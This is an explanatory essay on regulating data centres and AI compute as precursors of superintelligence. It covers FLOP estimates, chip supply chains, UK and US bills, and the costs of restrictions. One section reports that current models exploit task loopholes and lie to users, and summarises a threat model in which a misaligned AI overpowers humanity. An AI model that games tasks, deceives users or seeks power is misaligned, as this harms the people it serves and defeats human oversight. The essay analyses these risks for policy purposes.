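# Data centres and compute as dual-use precursors of superintelligence: limits, monitoring and shared costs

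## Computing power and how advanced AI is built

Companies build and run chatbots, coding assistants and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centres, which are large industrial buildings full of specialised computer chips and the power supply, cooling and cabling that the chips need. People in the field call this computing power "compute", which can mean both the hardware and the number of operations it performs. Since about 2010, developers have made AI more capable largely by using more compute, and many of them now say they want to build AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. Some researchers expect that to end in catastrophe and have proposed that governments limit compute to prevent it. Judging such a proposal requires knowing roughly how developers turn chips into AI and where the chips come from.

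### Chips, clusters and data centres

Nearly all current AI uses neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights, and running it consists mostly of multiplying and adding. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed to draw images on a screen, can do many of these calculations at once. Researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs in earnest around 2010 to 2012, and manufacturers now make versions specifically for AI data centres. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts count them in "H100-equivalents", named after a chip from the American company Nvidia.

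Training a large model on one chip would take too long, so developers link thousands of them into a cluster, a group connected closely enough to work on a single task. The chips in a cluster constantly exchange partial results, so they need very fast links and usually sit in one place. They also need a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses Nvidia's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight chips. At that rate, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw nearly 130 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

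The largest developers have many times that number. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Epoch AI has to infer most of this from power capacity, financial filings and analysts' estimates, and the ranges are wide, with Google DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis because the company has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, 0.2 at the end of 2023 and 1.9 two years later. These five developers probably use a minority of the world's AI compute. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents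 in May 2026.

### Training and inference

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. In the main stage for a language model, the program predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and after every batch of predictions it adjusts its weights slightly to make later predictions more accurate. Fine-tuning on selected examples is also training, as is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well on a task. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time somebody asks it a question or gives it a job.

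The unit for adding up this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate.) The total for a training run is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice; chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so the run performs

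100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The run in the example is more than eighty times larger and would use about 6% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The 40% is an assumption, and the result changes in proportion to it. With a quarter of the chips, the same computation would take four times as long, or 400 days, which matters for anyone hoping to limit training by limiting cluster size.

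A training run is one huge computing job, whereas inference consists of many small ones. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a few dozen chips might be enough to run a single copy of a large model, though serving millions of users takes thousands. In total, inference can use more compute than training. In estimates from around 2021, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business both put inference at 80 to 90% of the AI work on their hardware. Frontier developers, meaning those with the most capable models of the day, divide their compute differently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and development, and that most of its research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The FLOP count of a finished model therefore leaves out much of the computation its developer needed to produce it.

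### Why developers keep using more

Training compute for notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew roughly 350-million-fold in 13 years, according to the Epoch data that Sastry and colleagues use. Better chips account for only part of this growth, since computation per dollar doubled about every two years. The rest came from bigger clusters and budgets.

Developers were willing to pay because the returns were unusually predictable. Researchers can train a series of small models, measure each one's loss (its average error in predicting the next word) and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. The curve is close to a power law, in which loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is a small positive number. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about the same proportion, provided that the model and its training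 data grow as well.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than they predict its abilities. Performance on a task such as arithmetic can stay near zero through several increases in scale and then jump. Some of this suddenness is an artefact of scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly right answers hides gradual improvement, though such answers are often useless. So nobody can use a scaling law to work out how many FLOP a dangerous ability would require, or whether any amount would be enough.

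Compute is only one ingredient of advanced AI. The researchers who developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as their predecessors. Better algorithms yield more capability from the same amount of compute, so any fixed compute limit gradually becomes less effective. Some specialised systems also perform impressively with a small fraction of the compute a frontier model uses. Still, the most general and capable models have tended to be those trained with the most compute, and a developer without a large cluster has had little chance of building one.

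### Superintelligence and the dispute over its risk

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". As far as anyone knows, no such system exists. Scher and colleagues want governments to prevent the development of ASI until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

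Developers use an automated process to set a model's weights, and engineers cannot yet inspect those weights and say what the model would pursue in a situation unlike its training. Today's models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to stop it. Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that current methods would not produce a trustworthy system if the system were capable enough to overpower humanity. Such an AI might cause human extinction deliberately, to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival, and there would be no second attempt. Scher and colleagues also worry that once AI can do AI research, it might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or a few years. Support for a halt extends well beyond MIRI. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed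 a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support.

Some sceptics doubt that AI will become superhuman at everything. They argue that scaling laws describe errors in predicting text, that reducing those errors is not guaranteed to produce such ability, and that developers may run out of data, money or ideas first. Others accept that very capable AI may arrive. Some of them see no reason why it would seek power, while others expect progress to come in steps small enough for engineers to find and fix faults along the way, as they have with aircraft.

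Surveys do not settle the matter. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, a minority of respondents from leading AI conferences (38%) gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. The question assumed that AI would come to outperform people at all tasks, so the answers do not show how many respondents doubted that. MIRI replies that the case for prevention does not require anything close to certainty, because regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries guard against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%. That is a fair reply to anyone whose own estimate is near 10%, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks the whole chain of events is far-fetched. Every estimate in this dispute is a personal judgement.

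### Why compute is easier to govern than data or ideas

A government that wants to slow or steer AI needs an input to AI development that it can control. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and rate only compute high on all four properties they think make an input governable.

Large AI data centres are detectable because they can cover several football fields, need industrial cooling and a power supply that requires approval, and show up on satellite images. However, most large data centres house ordinary computing, and even where the chips are plainly for AI, an outsider cannot tell which models they are training or running. A determined state might also hide a site underground at extra cost, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer built underground. Developers might also learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

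Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. A chip doing one customer's work is also unavailable to others. Ideas are harder to restrict. In the 1970s the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Trained models resemble ideas in this respect, since anyone with a modest number of chips can run a copy once the weights have spread through theft or public release. Controlling compute is therefore much more effective at limiting the development of a frontier model than the use of one that has already spread.

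Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and link bandwidth, and the formula above then gives the maximum computation a site can perform in a given time. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, even at 100% utilisation, which no site can reach. There is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent, and citation counts are a poor substitute. However, a FLOP count measures effort and is only a rough proxy for how capable or dangerous the resulting model is.

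The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the equipment used to produce them, and newcomers need many years and a great deal of money to enter the industry.

### The supply chain, step by step

Lithography machines print the pattern of a circuit onto silicon. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed only one manufacturer of EUV machines, the Dutch company ASML. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts argue that a chipmaker could produce high-end chips without EUV, but significantly less efficiently.

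Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, as Lahiri reports in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* from Counterpoint Research's data. Samsung had about 6.4% and SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, about 5%. TrendForce, another market researcher, put TSMC's share at a record 72.5% one quarter earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, expects a share of only 44% for the year, apparently because his definition of the industry includes companies that make their own chips. These broad totals probably understate TSMC's position in AI, since AI chips need advanced processes, and TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market for those in 2020. But TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*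 (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought out devices on 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, before TSMC had one on the market.

AI processors need a fast supply of data to be useful. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which chipmakers mount in the same package as the processor, provides it, and three companies earn nearly all the revenue from HBM. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) puts their shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American company Micron (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The most likely newcomer is the Chinese company CXMT, which had 9% of the market for DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, in the third quarter (The Korea Times, *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3*, 2026). Much of CXMT's growth came from ordinary memory, and an analyst in *Micron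 closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (Herald Business) considers how fast it will expand into HBM the open question.

In chip design, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to figures from 2021 to 2023 that Sastry and colleagues collected. Its share of all AI chips is smaller, because Google designs a rival chip, the TPU, and uses it in its own data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google has around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on TPUs, so Google's own TPUs would make up nearly a fifth of the total. The other big buyers rely mainly on Nvidia.

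The companies that own the finished data centres are at the end of the chain. By Epoch AI's count, which does not capture every owner, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud companies, while Google divides its chips among Google DeepMind, its other internal work and outside customers. A regulator who wanted to know about a particular training run could therefore begin with a short list of owners, but would still have to ask each of them who was using the chips, and for what.

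## What it means to call data centres a dual-use precursor

A government that wants to prevent superintelligence can ban it, control what goes into making it, or do both. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban, wants both. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (2026), Leahy and Alfour describe superintelligence as systems "powerful enough to outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity". They use "precursor" to mean any tool, technology, technique, equipment or resource that is critical to developing such a system. They think every country should ban superintelligence, even if it has to act alone. They recommend monitoring and restricting precursors under international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

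The precursors Leahy and Alfour discuss are compute and the AI systems already in circulation. A data centre therefore counts as a precursor because of the chips inside it. Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on building data centres that applies only in the United States.

Controls on precursors are meant to work before anyone builds superintelligence, while the people involved are still dealing with chips and company accounts. Even if superintelligence is already illegal, that ban may not be enough, because nobody can say in advance which training run would produce it. If such a system is uncontrollable, as ControlAI believes, a law that applies only once somebody has built it applies too late.

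### The argument and its premises

The case for regulating compute as a dual-use precursor is that developers need a great deal of it to build superintelligence, but it also has many legitimate uses. On this argument, governments should regulate compute by amount and by use, rather than ban it or leave it unregulated.

The claim that compute is critical is well supported for AI as developers build it now, since the most general models have tended to be those with the largest training runs. The claim is weaker for future AI. Leahy and Alfour themselves argue that better algorithms have mattered about as much as scale, and that as algorithms improve, existing data centres might be enough to run a superintelligence. Compute can remain necessary while the amount needed keeps falling. If that amount fell to what an ordinary university owns, compute would still be critical in the sense of being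 necessary, but it would be nearly useless as a point of control. Policy therefore depends on the premise that superintelligence requires an amount of compute that few organisations have, which could stop being true.

Hardly anybody disputes that compute has large legitimate uses. Leahy and Alfour mention biology, where the protein-structure program AlphaFold and its successors have led to breakthroughs, as well as mathematics and software development. They also mention war, and this makes their use of "dual-use" slightly unusual. In export law the term normally means that a product has civilian and military applications, and the military ones are the worry. Leahy and Alfour treat military value as one more reason why a country should not give up compute on its own, and the use they want to prevent is the development of superintelligence. A government that adopts their scheme would be free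 to go on using AI in its armed forces, at least as far as the basic distinction goes. (They do suggest penalties for states that put general-purpose AI into the command and control of their military.)

Even if both premises are true, they do not establish that compute should be regulated by amount and use. They show only that there is a trade-off between danger and usefulness. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could accept AlphaFold's benefits and still want the data centres closed, and someone who thinks superintelligence is far-fetched could accept that it would need compute and still see no reason to regulate anything. Regulating by amount and use is the best answer only if a regulator can observe a difference between the dangerous activity and ordinary ones, and most of the practical difficulty of compute limits comes from this assumption. Amount helps a little, since a frontier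 training run needs thousands of chips, but so does serving a popular chatbot. Use is also hard to distinguish, because the same cluster can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model from one day to the next.

### Where the category ends

A definition that covers every critical resource could cover nearly everything, including the concrete, cooling water and electricians that data centres need. ControlAI has also written a narrower legal definition, in a bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, presented to the UK Parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's text of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* may differ in places from the one Sobel presented. It defines an "ASI precursor resource" as one that is measurable by quantity, capacity or throughput, that is an essential input to a process that materially contributes to superintelligence,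 and that the Home Secretary has specified in regulations. The bill requires the Home Secretary to specify compute, which it defines as the capacity to perform operations on circuits or devices "designed or configured primarily" to accelerate AI workloads.

A gaming card, the consumer version of a graphics processor, does the same kind of arithmetic as a data-centre chip, with less memory and slower links to other chips. Its maker designed it for games, so a card in a home computer falls outside the bill's definition. A few thousand of them in racks, set up to train models, would fall inside it through the word "configured". This seems the right result, but it means that a chip's status depends on what its owner has done with it, which can't be determined from the type of chip alone. A size threshold is easier to apply. One bill in the U.S. Congress defines a "covered data center" by a theoretical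 maximum capacity of 10^20 operations. If that figure is a rate per second, it equals about 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, far more than any hobbyist has.

A power station is harder to exclude on principle, because electricity is essential to training and easy to measure. But unlike chips, electricity is interchangeable and nearly all of it goes to other uses. Restricting the supply would therefore hurt everybody, and a developer could outbid most other users for what was left. Electricity is more useful to a regulator as evidence than as something to ration, because a site that draws a hundred megawatts is worth a visit.

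High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stronger candidate for a dual-use precursor than many things that sound more dangerous, because few companies make it and it goes mainly into AI processors. It performs no operations, so a loose stack of memory chips is probably not "compute" under the bill, but a minister could add it to the list.

The essay and the bill differ on whether a published algorithm counts as a precursor. Leahy and Alfour include techniques among precursors, and they complain that American companies publish key ones in research papers. An algorithm has no quantity, anyone can copy it, and a government cannot recall it once it is published. It therefore fails the bill's test of measurability. Excluding algorithms is a strength of the bill, because a duty to monitor the supply of an idea would mean monitoring what people read and write.

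Existing models are precursors in a different way from chips, because a developer can use them to write code, generate training data or run experiments for the next model. They are also products that millions of people use. Counting copies of a model would reveal little about what it can do, so the bill deals with models through their abilities, which it calls "precursor skills".

These cases suggest that something is worth regulating as a precursor if builders of superintelligence would need it in large amounts, other people mostly would not, and a regulator could count it and withhold it. Advanced AI chips in bulk do well on all of these criteria except the second. The bill makes only some of the criteria explicit and leaves the rest to the minister. It also makes resources easier to add to the list than skills. Adding a skill requires a vote of approval in Parliament, whereas regulations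 adding a resource would stand unless Parliament voted against them. A Home Secretary who wanted to add electricity would still have to show that it met the statutory conditions, but it is plainly measurable and essential, so keeping it off the list would be a political judgement.

### Chemicals and uranium

Chemical-weapons law has dealt with the same problem for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a precursor as any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, which is about as broad as Leahy and Alfour's definition. It manages this breadth by exempting toxic chemicals and their precursors from its definition of chemical weapons if their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and has them in types and quantities consistent with that purpose.

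The Convention also lists particular chemicals and imposes stricter duties for those with fewer peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol is a precursor of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks and dyes. Governments must declare to the Convention's inspectorate any plant that handles more than one tonne of it a year, and plants that handle more than ten tonnes can be inspected. For phosphorus trichloride, which the pesticide industry uses on a far larger scale, the duty to declare starts at 30 tonnes. Private companies own nearly all of these plants and continue to make ordinary products. The chemical industry's survival is evidence against the claim that a government cannot regulate a privately owned, widely useful input without crippling the industry.

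The analogy fails in one respect, because production uses up a chemical precursor but computation does not use up a chip. If a chemical plant bought fifty tonnes of a precursor and its products account for forty, inspectors can ask about the other ten and test samples for traces of a nerve agent. A chip is the same after three months on a forbidden training run, so unless somebody has kept trustworthy records, inspectors can count the chips but have no similar way to find out what their owner computed with them.

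Compute is often compared to uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "compute security" for measures that keep advanced AI chips with legitimate users and away from rogue actors, and compares these measures with export controls on fissile material and on chemical and biological agents. These measures mainly address who has the chips. A state could follow this advice fully, tracking every chip and catching every smuggler, and still let its own companies train models of any size. ControlAI wants limits on those companies as well. The two programmes use many of the same measures, such as chip registers and checks on buyers, so support for one is easily mistaken for support for the other.

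Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, draws a comparison with nuclear suppliers, which shifts the focus from the material to its sellers. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on what they will sell and on what conditions, and they later extended these controls to dual-use equipment. The approach works best when there are few sellers. The AI supply chain looks at least as promising on this count, because one company makes EUV lithography machines and three make high-bandwidth memory. Supplier controls are much less help with the millions of chips that companies have already bought.

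Nuclear regulators also have a physical basis for drawing a line. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors run on fuel of 3 to 5%, and bomb designers want around 90%. Inspectors classify uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in that form as roughly enough for a bomb. The 20% line is partly a convention, but reactor fuel will not explode like a bomb, and instruments can distinguish it from bomb material. Compute has no counterpart to enrichment. The same chips that predict how proteins fold would be used to train a superintelligence, and nobody knows whether there is a critical number of FLOP or what it would be. Any compute threshold in law is therefore a guess about danger with a safety margin, and legislators should expect to revise it.

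Ownership is different as well. States produced most of the world's weapons-usable material and kept it under military guard. Most AI compute belongs to a few American companies that rent it out or use it to serve customers. Like chemical inspectors, a regime for compute would therefore deal mostly with businesses that have shareholders and trade secrets. For this reason, and because compute has a wide range of civilian uses, chemical precursors seem to me to resemble it more closely than uranium does, although uranium gets most of the attention in the public debate.

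### Precursors in the UK bill

ControlAI's draft regulates compute more lightly than any other precursor. Clause 12 would let the Home Secretary designate companies that supply compute, beginning with those that have a significant share of the national total. A designated company would have to keep a register of its customers, listing how much compute each one receives and the purpose, "so far as is known to the provider". It would also file regular returns on its total capacity and largest customers. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report if it suspected that somebody was using its compute to commit an offence under the act. However, clause 12 does not oblige a cloud company to ask what its customers are doing, so a company that didn't ask could fill in its register honestly and reveal very little. Inspectors would have to find out the rest under clause 25, which allows them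 to enter sites, examine records and test AI systems.

The draft sets no limit on FLOP, chips or the size of a data centre, and restrictions on compute would come case by case. Under clause 26, the Home Secretary could order a person to stop using specified compute if that person was breaking the law or likely to, and the activity risked contributing to superintelligence. Clause 29 allows emergency directions even against people who have broken no rule, where a dangerous skill in their AI system is approaching a level that threatens national security. Such a direction could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it.

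The draft's rules on abilities are much stricter. Clause 5 lists four precursor abilities, each exercised without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these abilities, such as filtering training data (clause 13). Deliberately working to improve one would count as facilitating superintelligence (clause 7), for which an individual could go to prison for life. Clause 14 prohibits automated AI research and development, which the draft calls a "precursor accelerant", with the same penalties.

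Leahy and Alfour's reasoning about dual-use goods fits the clauses on compute better than these. A model that can break into systems on its own is also valuable to the people who defend them, yet clause 7 expressly rules out a defence that the work was meant to be beneficial. The restrictions would also bind British developers three months after the bill became law, whatever other countries did, although clause 32 would require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement covering superintelligence and its precursors. ControlAI could answer that AI which improves its own hacking or conducts its own research is so close to superintelligence that the case for a national ban already applies. That may be right, but it would make the boundary between superintelligence and its precursors less important than the essay suggests.

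The UK government will not support the bill. It does not consider a ban the "right approach" and is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the government had to take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but noted that existing rules already applied to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out, in discussing this bill, that bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

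### Precursors in the Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. Like the British draft, it would prohibit superintelligence and uses the word "precursor", but it applies the word to characteristics of AI systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. These correspond to the skills in the British draft. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar also told reporters that the bill targets AI that builds more advanced versions of itself, which corresponds to the British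 draft's accelerant.

The American bill uses training compute to define which models it covers. It would pause work on "advanced AI" until a new federal department had staff and rules, and companies would then need a charter from that department. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation would reach that threshold in about 29 days. DeepSeek-R1 would fall below that threshold.

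The two bills therefore regulate compute in almost opposite ways. The British draft would require suppliers to report who holds computing capacity, but sets no general limit on its use. The American bill would temporarily forbid a use of compute above a fixed amount, but Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September, does not mention registers of chips or inspections of data centres. The only measure in the summary that plausibly affects hardware is export controls, as an instrument of foreign policy. Sanders had proposed a moratorium on new data centres in a separate bill in March, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

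The sponsors also changed their definition of superintelligence during September, which moved the line between a precursor and a banned system. The summary of 3 September covered systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. On a strict reading, a court might have had to treat some models already on sale as superintelligence, and their owners would have had to stop using them. The release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, with a separate test for systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Under that definition, the same models are more likely to be precursors at most.

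The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the present Republican-majority Congress. Sanders intends to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

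## What data centres are worth and what restricting them would cost

Pausing large training runs, as the Sanders–Casar bill would, has quite different costs from halting the construction of data centres, as Sanders proposed in March. Separating four kinds of value makes these costs easier to compare. Data centres run AI services that people already pay for. Developers also need them to make better models, and investors put a price on those models before they exist. The chips and buildings are valuable as property that owners can rent out, sell or borrow against. And governments value computing power for military and strategic reasons.

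These values overlap. Investors pay for a chip because of the services it will run, so adding the chip's price to the profits from those services would count the same money twice. A fall in share prices also differs from a loss to society. If a company cancels a data centre, its shareholders lose the profits they expected, but the electricity, steel and engineers become available for other uses.

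### Services from existing models

Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.55 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. The company published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator in October before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter figures in November. Companies are legally liable for the numbers in such filings, though part-year results are usually unaudited.

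OpenAI's figures are less firm. The company said in March that it was earning $2 billion a month. In October a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI was presenting investors with annualised revenue of $50 billion, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The press has also obtained its audited statement for 2025, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises as revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. The two companies' revenues are only roughly comparable because they are counted differently. Anthropic records the customer's whole payment as revenue on certain sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

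Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than they gain. OpenAI has around one billion users, by Epoch AI's count, and those who use the free version may get a good deal of value that revenue doesn't measure. But some companies pay for AI tools that do little for them.

Studies of particular tasks have found clear gains from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among novices. Effects on whole jobs have been smaller. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers and matched their answers to official records. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and their pay and recorded hours hardly changed. One likely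 reason is that speeding up one step of a job often leaves the others as slow as before. Both studies concern chatbots much weaker than the systems of late 2026, so they are poor evidence of what current services are worth.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Companies are investing far more in data centres than AI developers currently earn. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. For all of 2026, Amazon forecasts $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, or $720–740 billion altogether. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and leave out other builders such as Oracle and SpaceX. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in May that worldwide AI capital spending would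 approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

Much of this money buys equipment that will not last long. Microsoft put about 75% of its capital spending in the third quarter into short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. A building or a grid connection can last for decades and be used for ordinary computing, but an AI chip loses value within a few years as faster ones come out. A long pause that left chips idle would therefore use up much of their commercial life.

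Lenders are exposed as well as shareholders. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (the cash left over after investment) of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. LaC News24 reports that these three companies, together with Microsoft and Oracle, issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year.

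Electricity gives a physical measure of the same growth. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 would supply about 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts on the same date in an internal memo. Outside forecasts cited by You put each company at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that all data centres together used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI accounted for only part of that.

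### How much compute serves customers

The cost of a training limit depends on how developers divide their compute between research and customers. Anthropic's IPO filing gives the best recent evidence. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27% served paying customers, up to 7% went to free access, and at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The 7% and 66% figures are partly Tom's Hardware's estimates.

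| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 69% | about 31% | press reports collected by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | estimate by Epoch AI from reported figures |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 52%, including internal use | at most 44% | company filing and estimates by Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66%, including internal use | at most 27% | company filing and estimates by Tom's Hardware |
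| MiniMax (China), January to September 2025 | 79% | 21% | company filing, from Epoch AI |
| Z.ai (China), first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | company filing, from Epoch AI |

These are shares of spending, and equal spending does not always mean equal computation. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* notes that experiments keep chips busy less consistently than final training runs do. Developers also do not have to publish the split, so Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want them to disclose it regularly and an independent auditor to check the disclosures.

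The proportions would differ for the world as a whole, because the five largest developers have less than half of its AI compute, by You's tentative estimate. If all five used two thirds of their compute for research, as Anthropic did in early 2026, their research would take up less than a third of the world's AI compute. The compute outside these five developers runs recommendation systems, image and speech models, scientific software and the products of smaller developers, some of whom also do research.

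### What each restriction would destroy

A cap on new training would leave existing models running. If developers stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now, as 80,000 Hours points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Scher and colleagues also designed their draft agreement to preserve current services, though they concede that it would mean giving up beneficial AI abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

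Services might expand for a while under a training cap. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has and that all of its work draws on one shared pool of chips. If it had given paying customers all the compute it used for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, they would have had about three and a half times as much. The real gain would be smaller, because some internal use keeps the company running and customers might not buy that much at current prices. A cap strict enough to prevent updates would also hurt customers, because existing services would slowly become dated. A coding assistant, for example, needs further training to learn new programming tools.

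A freeze on construction has almost the opposite effect, limiting the growth of services but allowing developers to go on using existing sites for research. AI chips were already scarce this year, and You reported a rise of about 30% in hourly GPU rental prices. A freeze would probably push prices up further, which would benefit companies that own chips at the expense of those that rent them. If owners could put new chips into old buildings, capacity could keep growing for years, since each generation of chips does more computation for the same electricity. A freeze that also covered replacements would shrink capacity as chips wore out.

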